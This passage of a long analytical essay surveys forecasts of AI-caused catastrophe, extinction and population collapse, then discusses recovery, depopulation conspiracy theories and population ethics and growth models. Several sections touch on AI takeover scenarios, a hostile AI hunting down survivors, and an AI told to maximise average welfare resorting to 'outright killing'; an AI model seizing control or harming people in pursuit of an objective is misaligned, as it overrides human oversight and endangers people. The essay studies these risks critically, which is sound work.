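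The table shows median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts. The institute counted it as a catastrophe if more than 10% of people died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 were left. The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
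|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A sudden collapse, in which more than half of humanity dies within five years, would be worse than what the institute calls a catastrophe but not as bad as extinction. The superforecasters' median probability for a collapse caused by AI should therefore lie between 0.38% and 2.13%, and the AI experts' between 3% and 12%. The institute's questions didn't cover slower declines, such as those from falling births or decades of neglect.

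After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy just as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered had originally given a 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Under the new assumption, they put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The 20 or so AI experts raised their estimate for 2100 from 2% to 6%, and gave 7% for 2200. Both groups thought extinction was several times more likely under this assumption, though still unlikely.

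### The newer expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts to track how opinions change, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about mass deaths and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if it is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. In the second case, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause.

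Experts think much smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 a single event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. When asked how this might happen, forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Fewer mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

One of the panel's questions is about something close to the early steps of the argument about rulers. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Losing democracy would remove one protection for people whose work had lost its value, but most authoritarian governments don't kill large numbers of their citizens.

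### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, had 2,778 participants. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at every task.

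The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% isn't an estimate of how likely people are to die.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they put the chance of catastrophe from people using AI for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm at 21%. They also put the chance of catastrophe from the centralisation of power above 10%, even if governments and companies take practical precautions.

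The threshold for these figures is far lower than for the institute's, which helps explain why they look alarming in comparison. A catastrophe in these figures can mean a million deaths, about 0.012% of the world's population, and a collapse would require more than 4,000 times as many. A loss of $100 billion also counts, even if no one dies, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

### Public forecasts

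On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, Tamay (2018) asks *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. The fall must happen within a five-year period, but it can have any cause. In August 2025 the 398 forecasters gave a median of 35%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 10% to 60%. The median is more than twice what the institute's experts later gave for a world of rapid AI progress.

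Two related questions ask whether such a catastrophe would result from a failure of AI, and whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) put the first at 28% in August 2025, when the second stood at 22%. Together the three answers imply:

*0.35 × 0.28 × 0.22 ≈ 2%*

At an earlier date, when Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* had 226 forecasters on the last question, the answers were 30%, 37% and 68%:

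*0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 8%*

The implied chance that AI kills nearly everyone fell by almost three quarters, mostly because of the last answer. After only 15 more people had made a forecast, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 45%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 13% to 86%. Nothing in the world had changed enough to justify such swings. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 Metaculus forecasts put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points due to AI.

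### Deliberate killing by people

Some of these questions would cover a deliberate reduction of the population, but none isolates it. The tournament's questions covered nuclear war and engineered diseases, but not who might intend the deaths. Metaculus asks about failures of AI, and a robot army that killed billions on a ruler's orders would arguably not count as one. Saeri and colleagues ask about people using AI as a weapon, but their category ranges from malware to nuclear explosives.

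Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. The fuller quotation in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that this includes things going wrong with people, organisations and nation states, although people often quote it as a forecast of AI takeover. The estimate includes no separate figure for human actors and no number of deaths.

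### Why the estimates differ so much

Individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. The same list has Paul Christiano at 46%, but he puts the probability that most people die because of an AI takeover at only 11%. The 46% also includes takeovers that most people survive and other ways in which humanity might permanently spoil its future.

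The estimates also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the end of the world. Selection can be much stronger, as at the Harvard event, where the audience's median estimate before the talks was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers.

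The form of the answer can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Readers asked whether experts would also give lower estimates in odds. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among people who already had a view or were used to probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even a thousandfold difference would be large.

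Substantial disagreement remains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find its causes by bringing together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period this century, which is the closest any of these studies comes to asking about a population collapse. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

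The two groups also disagreed widely about timing. The concerned participants expected AI to displace humans, perhaps with human consent, by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450. The later date helps explain why the sceptics saw little danger before 2100.

Some AI researchers may not know the arguments. A survey by Severin Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled machine learning specialists had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Familiarity doesn't make somebody right, though, because people who find an idea convincing are also more likely to read about it.

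### How little there is to check them against

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, which is hardly possible here. There has been at most one comparable disaster in history, the Black Death, which may have killed between a tenth and a fifth of humanity. If a catastrophe on that scale happens about once every 700 years, the chance of one in the rest of this century is roughly 10%. This is close to the superforecasters' 9%, but a single medieval plague is very weak evidence about the risk from AI.

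The passing of time will help only slowly. For 2050, the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the superforecasters put it at 0.73%. Suppose that someone trusts both groups equally today and that no catastrophe happens by 2050:

*new confidence in the experts = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9927) ≈ 49%*

Even 25 years without a catastrophe would barely strengthen the superforecasters' case. The usual rewards for accuracy don't work either, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The institute tried to get around this by paying people to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk, but the superforecasters among them may just have known their colleagues' opinions well.

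*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their record on these short-term questions gives no reason to trust one group's extinction forecasts over the other's.

Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too cautious. The median expert described by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved one. Risk estimates that were low because people thought powerful AI was far away should therefore probably rise, though the result doesn't show whether such AI would kill anyone.

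### The strongest sceptics

Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* argues that nobody has given a plausible account of how AI could kill everyone, including people in Siberia and the Amazon. Proposed methods include microscopic factories that release nerve gas everywhere at once. If believers answer that a superintelligence could do things that look like magic to us, then anything might happen, including nothing. The essay also rejects the argument that a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. By that logic, someone could persuade you never to sneeze again by claiming that your next sneeze would destroy the universe.

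This is a good objection to near-certainty about extinction. It does less to rule out a collapse, because killing more than half of humanity doesn't require reaching every village in Siberia. The essay cites a study in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia leaves three billion people alive. About eight billion people were alive when the essay appeared, so that would be a collapse caused by existing weapons. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill far fewer people, less than a quarter of humanity. The difference depends mainly on how many people would starve afterwards.

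Sceptics in the tournament raised more practical doubts. They argued that killing people in remote places would take a lot of resources and bring an AI system little benefit, and that people would defend themselves. AI might improve security as well as threaten it, governments might keep it away from critical systems, and a system seeking resources might look for them in space. The researcher James Fodor has put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%.

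Most of these doubts concern AI acting by itself, so they do little to reduce the worry about rulers, who could use ordinary weapons and already control critical systems. The best reason to doubt that rulers would cause a collapse is that they may lack a motive, since keeping people alive would cost a rich elite so little.

### When survivors could recover

Losing half or even 99% of humanity would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this unrecoverable collapse and distinguishes it from extinction and permanent dystopia. According to Undark's review of the book (2020), Ord thinks even a severe pandemic would leave enough people to rebuild.

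Luisa Rodriguez examined how bad a disaster would have to be for the survivors to die out within about a generation. In each case below, Rodriguez assumes that governments and modern supplies of food, water and power fail everywhere.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
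| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a much colder climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Similar or worse, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors would at first rely on stored food, fuel and tools. Rodriguez calls this a grace period, during which they could learn to farm, fish and hunt. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming and would need to learn much less. As few as 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes, might have the genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth.

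The survivors would also be scattered, so a drought or an epidemic in one place would spare the others. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is:

*0.99^80 ≈ 45%*

If each surviving group has a 90% chance of dying out, the highest Rodriguez considers plausible, the chance of human extinction is only about 1 in 5,000. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

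Rodriguez presents the work as a first step and says that parts of it took less than an hour. Forecasters on Metaculus are more pessimistic. In Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021), 44 forecasters gave a 29% chance that a fall below 400 million by 2100 would lead to extinction within 20 years. If extinction did not follow, the 31 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gave a 61% chance that the population would return to five billion by the year 3000. For a fall below 100 million, the estimate in Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) is that the population would take 1,300 years to pass one billion again. These groups are small, and some forecasters may have been imagining a hostile AI that was still active.

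Surviving is also easier than rebuilding industry. The philosopher William MacAskill considers the loss of 99% of humanity, which would leave about as many people as lived in 2500 BC. According to A Happier World's summary of his chapter, the survivors would still have machines, buildings and written knowledge, and would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries. Coal is the main worry, because people have already dug up much of what is easy to reach. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan.

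*Irrecoverable collapse* questions the common assumption that humanity would recover. Low fertility is one reason for doubt. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that customs about family size change slowly, so survivors used to having one or two children might keep shrinking in number. A return to farming without modern contraception would probably raise births, but many more children would die.

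Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, summarizes its conclusion in a comment on A Happier World's post. Belfield thinks extinction after a collapse and a permanent failure to recover are both unlikely but can't be ruled out. Belfield is more concerned with which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

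### How automation changes recovery

Machines could make recovery much easier. *Population After a Catastrophe* points out that after some catastrophes involving AI, there might be more industry than before even with 90% of people dead. Robots could farm and repair power stations, and AI systems could teach skills that no living person had, so the survivors would not need to start again from hunting and gathering.

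All of this depends on who controls the machines. Rodriguez's calculation assumes that the disaster is over and that each group survives or dies out independently of the others, which is reasonable after a plague or an asteroid impact. But a hostile government or AI system would still be there after the initial disaster. If there is a 10% chance that the same machines hunt down every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Machines might also occupy the best land, and survivors who had always relied on machines would have fewer skills.

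The usual discussion of collapse would not apply well to a world with a small elite and an army of robots, because technology would be intact and the elite could increase its numbers whenever it liked. The important question would be whether the survivors' descendants could ever live freely, and Belfield puts this political question first.

### Scenarios and conspiracy theories

Depopulation theories draw on much of the same material as these scenarios. In a Substack newsletter from autumn 2026, the American writer Leo Hohmann claims that Bill Gates and other "technocrats" want a mass die-off and that AI will give them an excuse by making most people unnecessary. In *How to Survive the AI Human Extermination Agenda*, healthranger claims that "globalist elites" are building the means for a mass cull. The table compares such theories with Carvalho's worst case and the other scenarios.

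| | Scenarios | Depopulation theories |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Population could fall if machines replace people and certain other things happen | Somebody is already carrying out a plan |
| Cause | Incentives that would affect whoever held power | Named people or a secret group |
| Probability | Usually well short of certain, and sometimes not stated | Certain or nearly certain |
| What would count against it | Highly automated countries that keep supporting people who don't work | Usually nothing, since unrelated bad news counts as confirmation |

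These differences are not always clear. Carvalho calls the outcome a tail risk but gives no number, and Yampolskiy's 99.9% is as confident as anything healthranger writes. Predictions about a future economy are also hard to disprove before it exists. The Truthdig essay names people without alleging a secret plan to kill. It accuses leading figures in AI of pursuing a utopia that might eliminate many groups of people, and it bases that accusation on what they have published.

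Hohmann's predictions include manufactured pandemics, engineered famines and worse health care. Hohmann doesn't explain how to tell a planned disaster from an unplanned one, so an ordinary pandemic or a poor harvest would seem to confirm them. Hohmann already treats diesel shortages and smaller cattle herds as signs that billionaires knew what was coming. Hohmann and healthranger blame the same elites but disagree about the danger from AI. Hohmann thinks that AI probably won't kill people and that warnings about it are a distraction, whereas healthranger expects it to try to exterminate humanity.

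Past plans to kill millions left evidence. The German plan to starve people in the occupied Soviet Union, for example, appears in the minutes of a meeting of officials on 2 May 1941. Similar evidence, such as orders, budgets or testimony, would make an allegation of a depopulation plan a serious charge, but neither Hohmann nor healthranger produces any.

### How a warning becomes a plan

In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that AI might create a "useless class" of people whom nobody could profitably employ, and that elites might then see little point in paying for the health of the poor. Drago and Laine make a similar argument about governments funded by AI. Near the end of the book, Harari describes its scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies, and invites readers to prevent the ones they dislike.

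Some versions of the depopulation theory treat these remarks as a policy announcement, often because Harari has spoken at the World Economic Forum. Hohmann uses a milder remark, that feeling unneeded is worse than feeling oppressed, in a story that ends with planned deaths. Hohmann also speaks of "useless eaters", a term that Nazi propaganda used for disabled people. Harari's phrase unkindly described people's value to employers, but it didn't imply that anybody should die.

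Believers also cite a remark Gates made in a 2010 talk about climate change. He said that the world had 6.8 billion people and was heading for about nine billion, and that with better vaccines, health care and reproductive services, "we could lower that by perhaps 10 or 15 percent". His point was that parents have fewer children when they can expect them to survive. Believers take the remark as an admission that vaccines are meant to kill, a reading that the fact-checking site Snopes has rejected. It also contradicts his figures, because 15 percent less than nine billion is about 7.7 billion, almost a billion more people than were alive when he spoke.

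Hohmann's newsletter begins with newer warnings, supposedly from Gates and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI could kill a billion people or more. It quotes neither of them and gives no date or occasion, so readers can't tell whether these were forecasts, hypothetical examples or misquotations. Altman did once call superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But fearing an outcome doesn't mean wanting it, and someone who planned to kill most of humanity would have little reason to warn the public first.

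Yampolskiy's 99.9% figure is one researcher's opinion about AI that nobody can control, but healthranger calls it "a statistical certainty". healthranger also claims that elites are steering events, although an AI that nobody could control would presumably kill them too.

### Whether the scenarios make the theories more believable

Critics can fairly object that scholars who write about elites eliminating everyone else give conspiracy theorists something respectable to quote. For example, healthranger relies on Yampolskiy this way, and someone could just as easily quote a sentence from Carvalho about the end of the masses without its conditions. Such theories can do harm, because people who think that vaccines are part of a plot may refuse them, and others may threaten the supposed plotters.

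Economists probably wouldn't help much by keeping quiet. People can see for themselves that AI might take their jobs and that a few companies control it, and Hohmann and healthranger will discuss where that could lead if economists won't. CBS News covered gradual disempowerment without casting anyone as a villain, and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

Writers can reduce the risk by stating the conditions and the probability in the same sentence as the frightening outcome, which Carvalho's two-sentence account of elimination doesn't do. They can also say what people could do about it. Carvalho's remedies would restrain an elite whether or not its members had bad intentions. healthranger recommends storing food, having a private well and shopping at the HealthRangerStore. These measures might help a family through a power cut, but they wouldn't change who controls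 the machines.

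## What a smaller population would mean for welfare

The world could end up with 100 million people because eight generations freely chose to have few children, or because somebody killed billions. We therefore can't tell from the final number alone whether the change was good or bad. What happens to people while the population falls is a separate question from how well people live afterwards.

Killing takes away the rest of the victims' lives. If the population fell from ten billion to 100 million this way within a few years, 9.9 billion people would die early. Famine also kills people, usually after months of suffering, and can permanently damage the health of children who survive. Forced sterilisation and forced abortion kill far fewer people but injure many and take a very personal decision away from them. If the population falls because people freely choose to have fewer children, it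 causes none of these harms. The choice may be less free than it looks, though, because some people who want children can't afford them or can't find a partner.

A massacre or a famine is terrible even if the survivors' descendants have wonderful lives. A decline that comes from people freely choosing to have fewer children is harder to judge, because whether it is bad depends mostly on what the smaller population is like.

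### Average and total welfare

Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale where zero is a life just barely worth living, and compare these two worlds:

| | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large world | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion |
| Small world | 100 million | 500 | 50 billion |

The small world has ten times the average welfare of the large world but a tenth of its total welfare. People in the small world would need an average welfare of 5,000 to match the large world's total.

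Henry Sidgwick noticed the conflict in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and sided with the total. He thought a larger population is better as long as the happiness of the additional people outweighs what everyone else loses. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this view can rank a huge population whose lives are hardly worth living above a smaller one with much better lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a trillion people with a welfare of 0.6 have a total of 600 billion, which is more than the large world's total.

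Judging populations by average welfare has its own problems. A child with a welfare of 400 would lower the average in the small world, even if the child was glad to be alive and nobody else lost anything. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI system told to maximise average welfare would aim for a small population, and might use anything from birth control to "outright killing" to get one. Killing raises the average only if the system counts just the people alive at each moment. If it counted whole lives, including those it had cut short, killing would usually lower the average.

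Growiec and Prettner also describe a compromise in which numbers count, but less than fully. Simplified, it is:

*value = population^ν × average welfare*

The number *ν* is 0 for someone who cares only about average welfare and 1 for someone who cares only about total welfare. The two worlds in the table tie when *ν* is one half. Nobody has a convincing way to choose *ν*, and moving it from slightly below one half to slightly above would reverse the ranking of the two worlds.

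### People who are never born

Some philosophers reject both measures and hold the person-affecting view, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson wrote in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people". Someone who is never born can't miss anything, so when a population shrinks because people choose small families, the smaller number itself harms nobody. The decline can still harm people who do exist, for example if too few workers are left to look after the old. The view also explains why killing 9.9 billion people is so much worse than 9.9 billion people never being born.

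The main difficulty for the person-affecting view is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us exists only because our parents conceived a child at a particular time. Any large policy change affects who meets whom and when, so after a century or two the people born will be entirely different from those who would have been born without it. In Parfit's example, a community uses up its natural resources and leaves its descendants much poorer. But those descendants would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy made none of them worse off, so under the person-affecting view it did not harm them.

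The same would be true of a government that let a small elite take permanent control of the machines. People born under that elite in 2300 might have a welfare of 5, while the people born without it would have had a welfare of 50, but these would be different people. Defenders can reply that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. That seems right, but defenders who say this give up the principle that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for a particular person.

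### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In the example, people in the small world are much better off than people in the large one. Many growth economists would expect the opposite, because a larger population produces more ideas and everyone can use them. When one builder uses Pythagoras's theorem, for example, every other builder can still use it.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out what this implies for a shrinking population. In the simplest model of Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, knowledge grows in proportion to the number of people:

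*yearly growth rate of knowledge = α × population*

The number *α* is the average contribution of one person. If the population falls by a constant share *η* each year, then:

*population after t years = population today × e^(−ηt)*

The growth rate of knowledge falls just as fast. Each year's growth is a little smaller than the last, and all future growth adds up to a finite sum, *g ÷ η*, where *g* is today's growth rate. If income rises in step with knowledge, it approaches a ceiling:

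*final income = today's income × e^(g ÷ η)*

If income is currently growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income eventually levels off at *e* (about 2.7) times today's level. The starting population in the table is ten billion.

| Years from now | Population | Yearly growth in income | Income compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.7 billion | 0.37% | 1.9 |
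| 200 | 1.4 billion | 0.14% | 2.4 |
| 300 | 500 million | 0.05% | 2.6 |
| 500 | 67 million | 0.007% | 2.7 |

Income would stop growing at a lower level if ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as studies of several areas of research suggest. In that case, Jones estimates that income would end up only about 60–90% higher than today.

In this model, even a small population can keep getting richer as long as it stops shrinking. A constant population of one billion would keep adding ideas and would eventually pass any given level of income, though perhaps very slowly. Jones also finds that waiting too long to reverse the decline could make it permanent. Once there is a great deal of knowledge per person, the ideas that additional children would contribute matter less, and even a government that wanted the best for everyone would no longer try to reverse the decline. In Jones's calculations,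 this happens when productivity growth has dropped to about 0.1% a year.

Jones stressed in an interview with Stanford's business school that living standards never fall in the model (Gilson 2022, *Baby Bust*). They could fall if people also lost knowledge, which Jones left out of the model.

Fewer people would also have more land each. By the production formula used earlier for wages, a population 99% smaller would produce about four times as much per person (100^0.3 ≈ 4). New ideas would multiply that by 2.7, making people almost 11 times richer, close to the small world's tenfold advantage in welfare in the example. But welfare probably rises more slowly than income, and the formula may fail at such extremes. Jones doubts that a Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth to herself would be enormously rich. Machines and buildings would not make up the shortfall, because they wear out by 3–5%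 a year and a shrinking workforce would replace fewer of them.

### When machines produce ideas

Jones said in 2022 that the model was not a forecast and that AI might keep living standards rising even as the population fell. The simple equation would become:

*yearly growth rate of knowledge = α × (people + machine researchers)*

If machines contributed as much to research as one billion people and never improved, growth in the example would level off at 0.1% a year instead of falling to zero, and income would grow without limit.

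Machines have begun to make such contributions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 of its agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. But unlike a mathematical proof, a new drug has to go through trials and be manufactured.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies how much such bottlenecks matter. In its model every task is essential, so the slowest tasks limit the whole economy's output. Even if machines did all office and other mental work infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two thirds of the economy would be no more productive. Growth still accelerates, because machines also help produce ideas, which lead to better machines. It reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but becomes explosive around 2060 if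 the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1% a year, so they don't test what happens when it shrinks. Their equations suggest that if some essential tasks always need people, a shrinking population would produce less and have less to spend on research, so a ceiling on income would eventually return, probably at a much higher level. If machines could do every task, the number of people would no longer limit the number of ideas.

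Others doubt that AI will soon make up for a smaller population. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024) simulates three ways in which AI could help researchers and finds that AI alone may not be enough to speed up the production of ideas indefinitely. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones still expects AI to have only a modest effect on total growth for some time. These estimates rely heavily on past automation, when machines did little research of their own, so they may well be too low.

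Full automation would therefore remove the main economic argument for a large population. People would no longer be needed to invent or make things, so a ruler who cared only about output would have one less reason to keep them alive. The remaining reasons to want more people would be that their lives are good for them and that other people value their company.

### Whether a small population is more likely to die out

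Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors of the first could have descendants for millions of years. His conclusion is hard to deny on the total view, but most people are right on the person-affecting view, since the first war kills 99% of humanity and the second kills only one percentage point more.

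A slow decline could lead to the same loss without a war. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears address people who think the far future matters enormously. If the whole world settled at the United States' 2020 fertility rate, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so about four fifths of all human births would already have happened. By comparison, the philosopher William MacAskill has imagined some 50,000 trillion future people, assuming ten billion live on Earth at a time for another 500 million years.

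Geruso and Spears don't expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. Their worry is that a population of a few million might not survive a disaster that a larger one could prevent. Some protective measures cost the same however many people they protect. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and everyone earns $20,000 a year:

*10 billion people × $20,000 × 0.1% tax = $200 billion*

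*10 million people × $20,000 × 50% tax = $100 billion*

The larger population can raise twice as much money with a tax that people would hardly notice. It would probably also be richer per person, because more people can specialise. Geruso and Spears doubt that a world with far fewer people would have had enough molecular biologists to develop a COVID-19 vaccine as quickly as ours did.

The argument is strongest for dangers whose likelihood doesn't depend on population size, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and these are rare. Growiec and Prettner report that humanity could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.03% a century or less. Geruso and Spears set aside threats whose likelihood does depend on population size. If the same share of people had the means and the wish to release an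 engineered disease, a population 99% smaller would have about 99% fewer people who might do it. A fully automated economy could also build the rockets without many taxpayers.

Geruso and Spears accept that AI might make depopulation unimportant, perhaps because AI systems will have good lives of their own, but they don't think anyone should count on that before the number of scientists and engineers shrinks. As a warning about the next two centuries, this seems more reasonable now than when they wrote it, because it holds even if AI keeps progressing, as long as some essential work still needs people.

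### Why decline might matter less

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander argues that falling birth rates are a real but lesser problem. Countries that lose many people would still have large populations by past standards. The UN's current projection for China is lower than the one Alexander used, but it still puts the country's population in 2100 above the roughly 500 million of the early twentieth century.

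Alexander also thinks that other changes will affect innovation more than population decline will. Between 1820 and 1920, a world with 10–20% of today's population produced the railway, electric power and the aeroplane. Discoveries have since become harder, and Alexander estimates that science needs about ten times as many researchers every century to keep its pace. Without that growth, innovation in 2100 might be at 10% of its present rate, and a population 30% smaller would reduce that to 7%. This is a good reason not to panic about a 30% decline, but it is little evidence about the effects of a 99% decline.

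Ageing is a more immediate problem, since fewer workers have to support more pensioners. Alexander expects later retirement rather than disaster, and adds that it is inconsistent to worry about both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines. But one could follow the other. A country might struggle to staff its care homes in the 2030s and later have no jobs for most of its people.

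Alexander mainly argues that technology will transform the world before population decline matters much, and gives only a 5–10% chance that neither AI nor genetic engineering will do so by 2100. If that's right, forecasts of labour shortages in 2100 are pointless. But population size could still matter, because the transformation might itself reduce the population.

Some people would welcome a smaller population. Cowen expects housing to become cheaper as cities empty, which would help young buyers at the expense of owners. Others would welcome it for environmental reasons, because each person uses land and energy and causes pollution. But the decline would come too late to help much with climate change. Governments aim to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere within a few decades, and a change in birth rates now would barely affect the population by then. A larger economy could also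 better afford to remove the carbon dioxide already there. Jones describes a race between the problems people cause and the ideas they produce, and thinks the ideas have won so far.

Over centuries, a smaller population could leave far more land to forests and wild animals. People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens. If those animals' lives are as bad as critics of factory farming believe, fewer people could mean less suffering overall, even if total human welfare fell. These benefits depend on the freed land and energy staying unused, and a small elite with an enormous number of machines could damage nature more than the whole human population does now.

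### Weighing extinction against growth

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the vast wealth AI could bring. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two futures. In one, AI never takes over, nobody dies because of it, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows much faster, but humanity may die out.

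The answer depends on how much good it does people to become very rich. One version of the model assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The other, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, has an upper limit:

*welfare in a year = 1 − (1 ÷ consumption)*

Consumption is measured in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Someone who consumes ten times the minimum has a welfare of 0.9, someone who consumes a hundred times the minimum has 0.99, and welfare can't rise above 1 however much a person consumes. The results in the table are for growth of 30% a year under AI and a planner who values each year's welfare 3% less than the previous year's.

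| | No limit to the benefit of wealth | An upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 42 years after the takeover | 379 years after the takeover |
| Share of consumption worth giving up every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% | Almost all |

The 87.5% in the first column is a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because at that rate of growth people would make up the loss in about seven years.

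The figure of 1 in 100,000 is much less reliable. The published results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the bare minimum, which is far too high and leaves people with almost nothing to gain from growth. Someone who spends $60 a day consumes 20 times the extreme poverty line of $3. With a starting level of 20 times the minimum, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 2.7% with the upper limit and about 72% without it. The 2.7% is about half the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, whereas 1 in 100,000 is thousands of times lower.

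Growiec and Prettner's planner maximises average welfare. If the population grew or shrank at a constant rate, maximising total welfare instead would change only how heavily the planner discounts the future. With a population shrinking by 1% a year, the planner would discount the future at 4% a year instead of 3%, because fewer people would be alive in later years.

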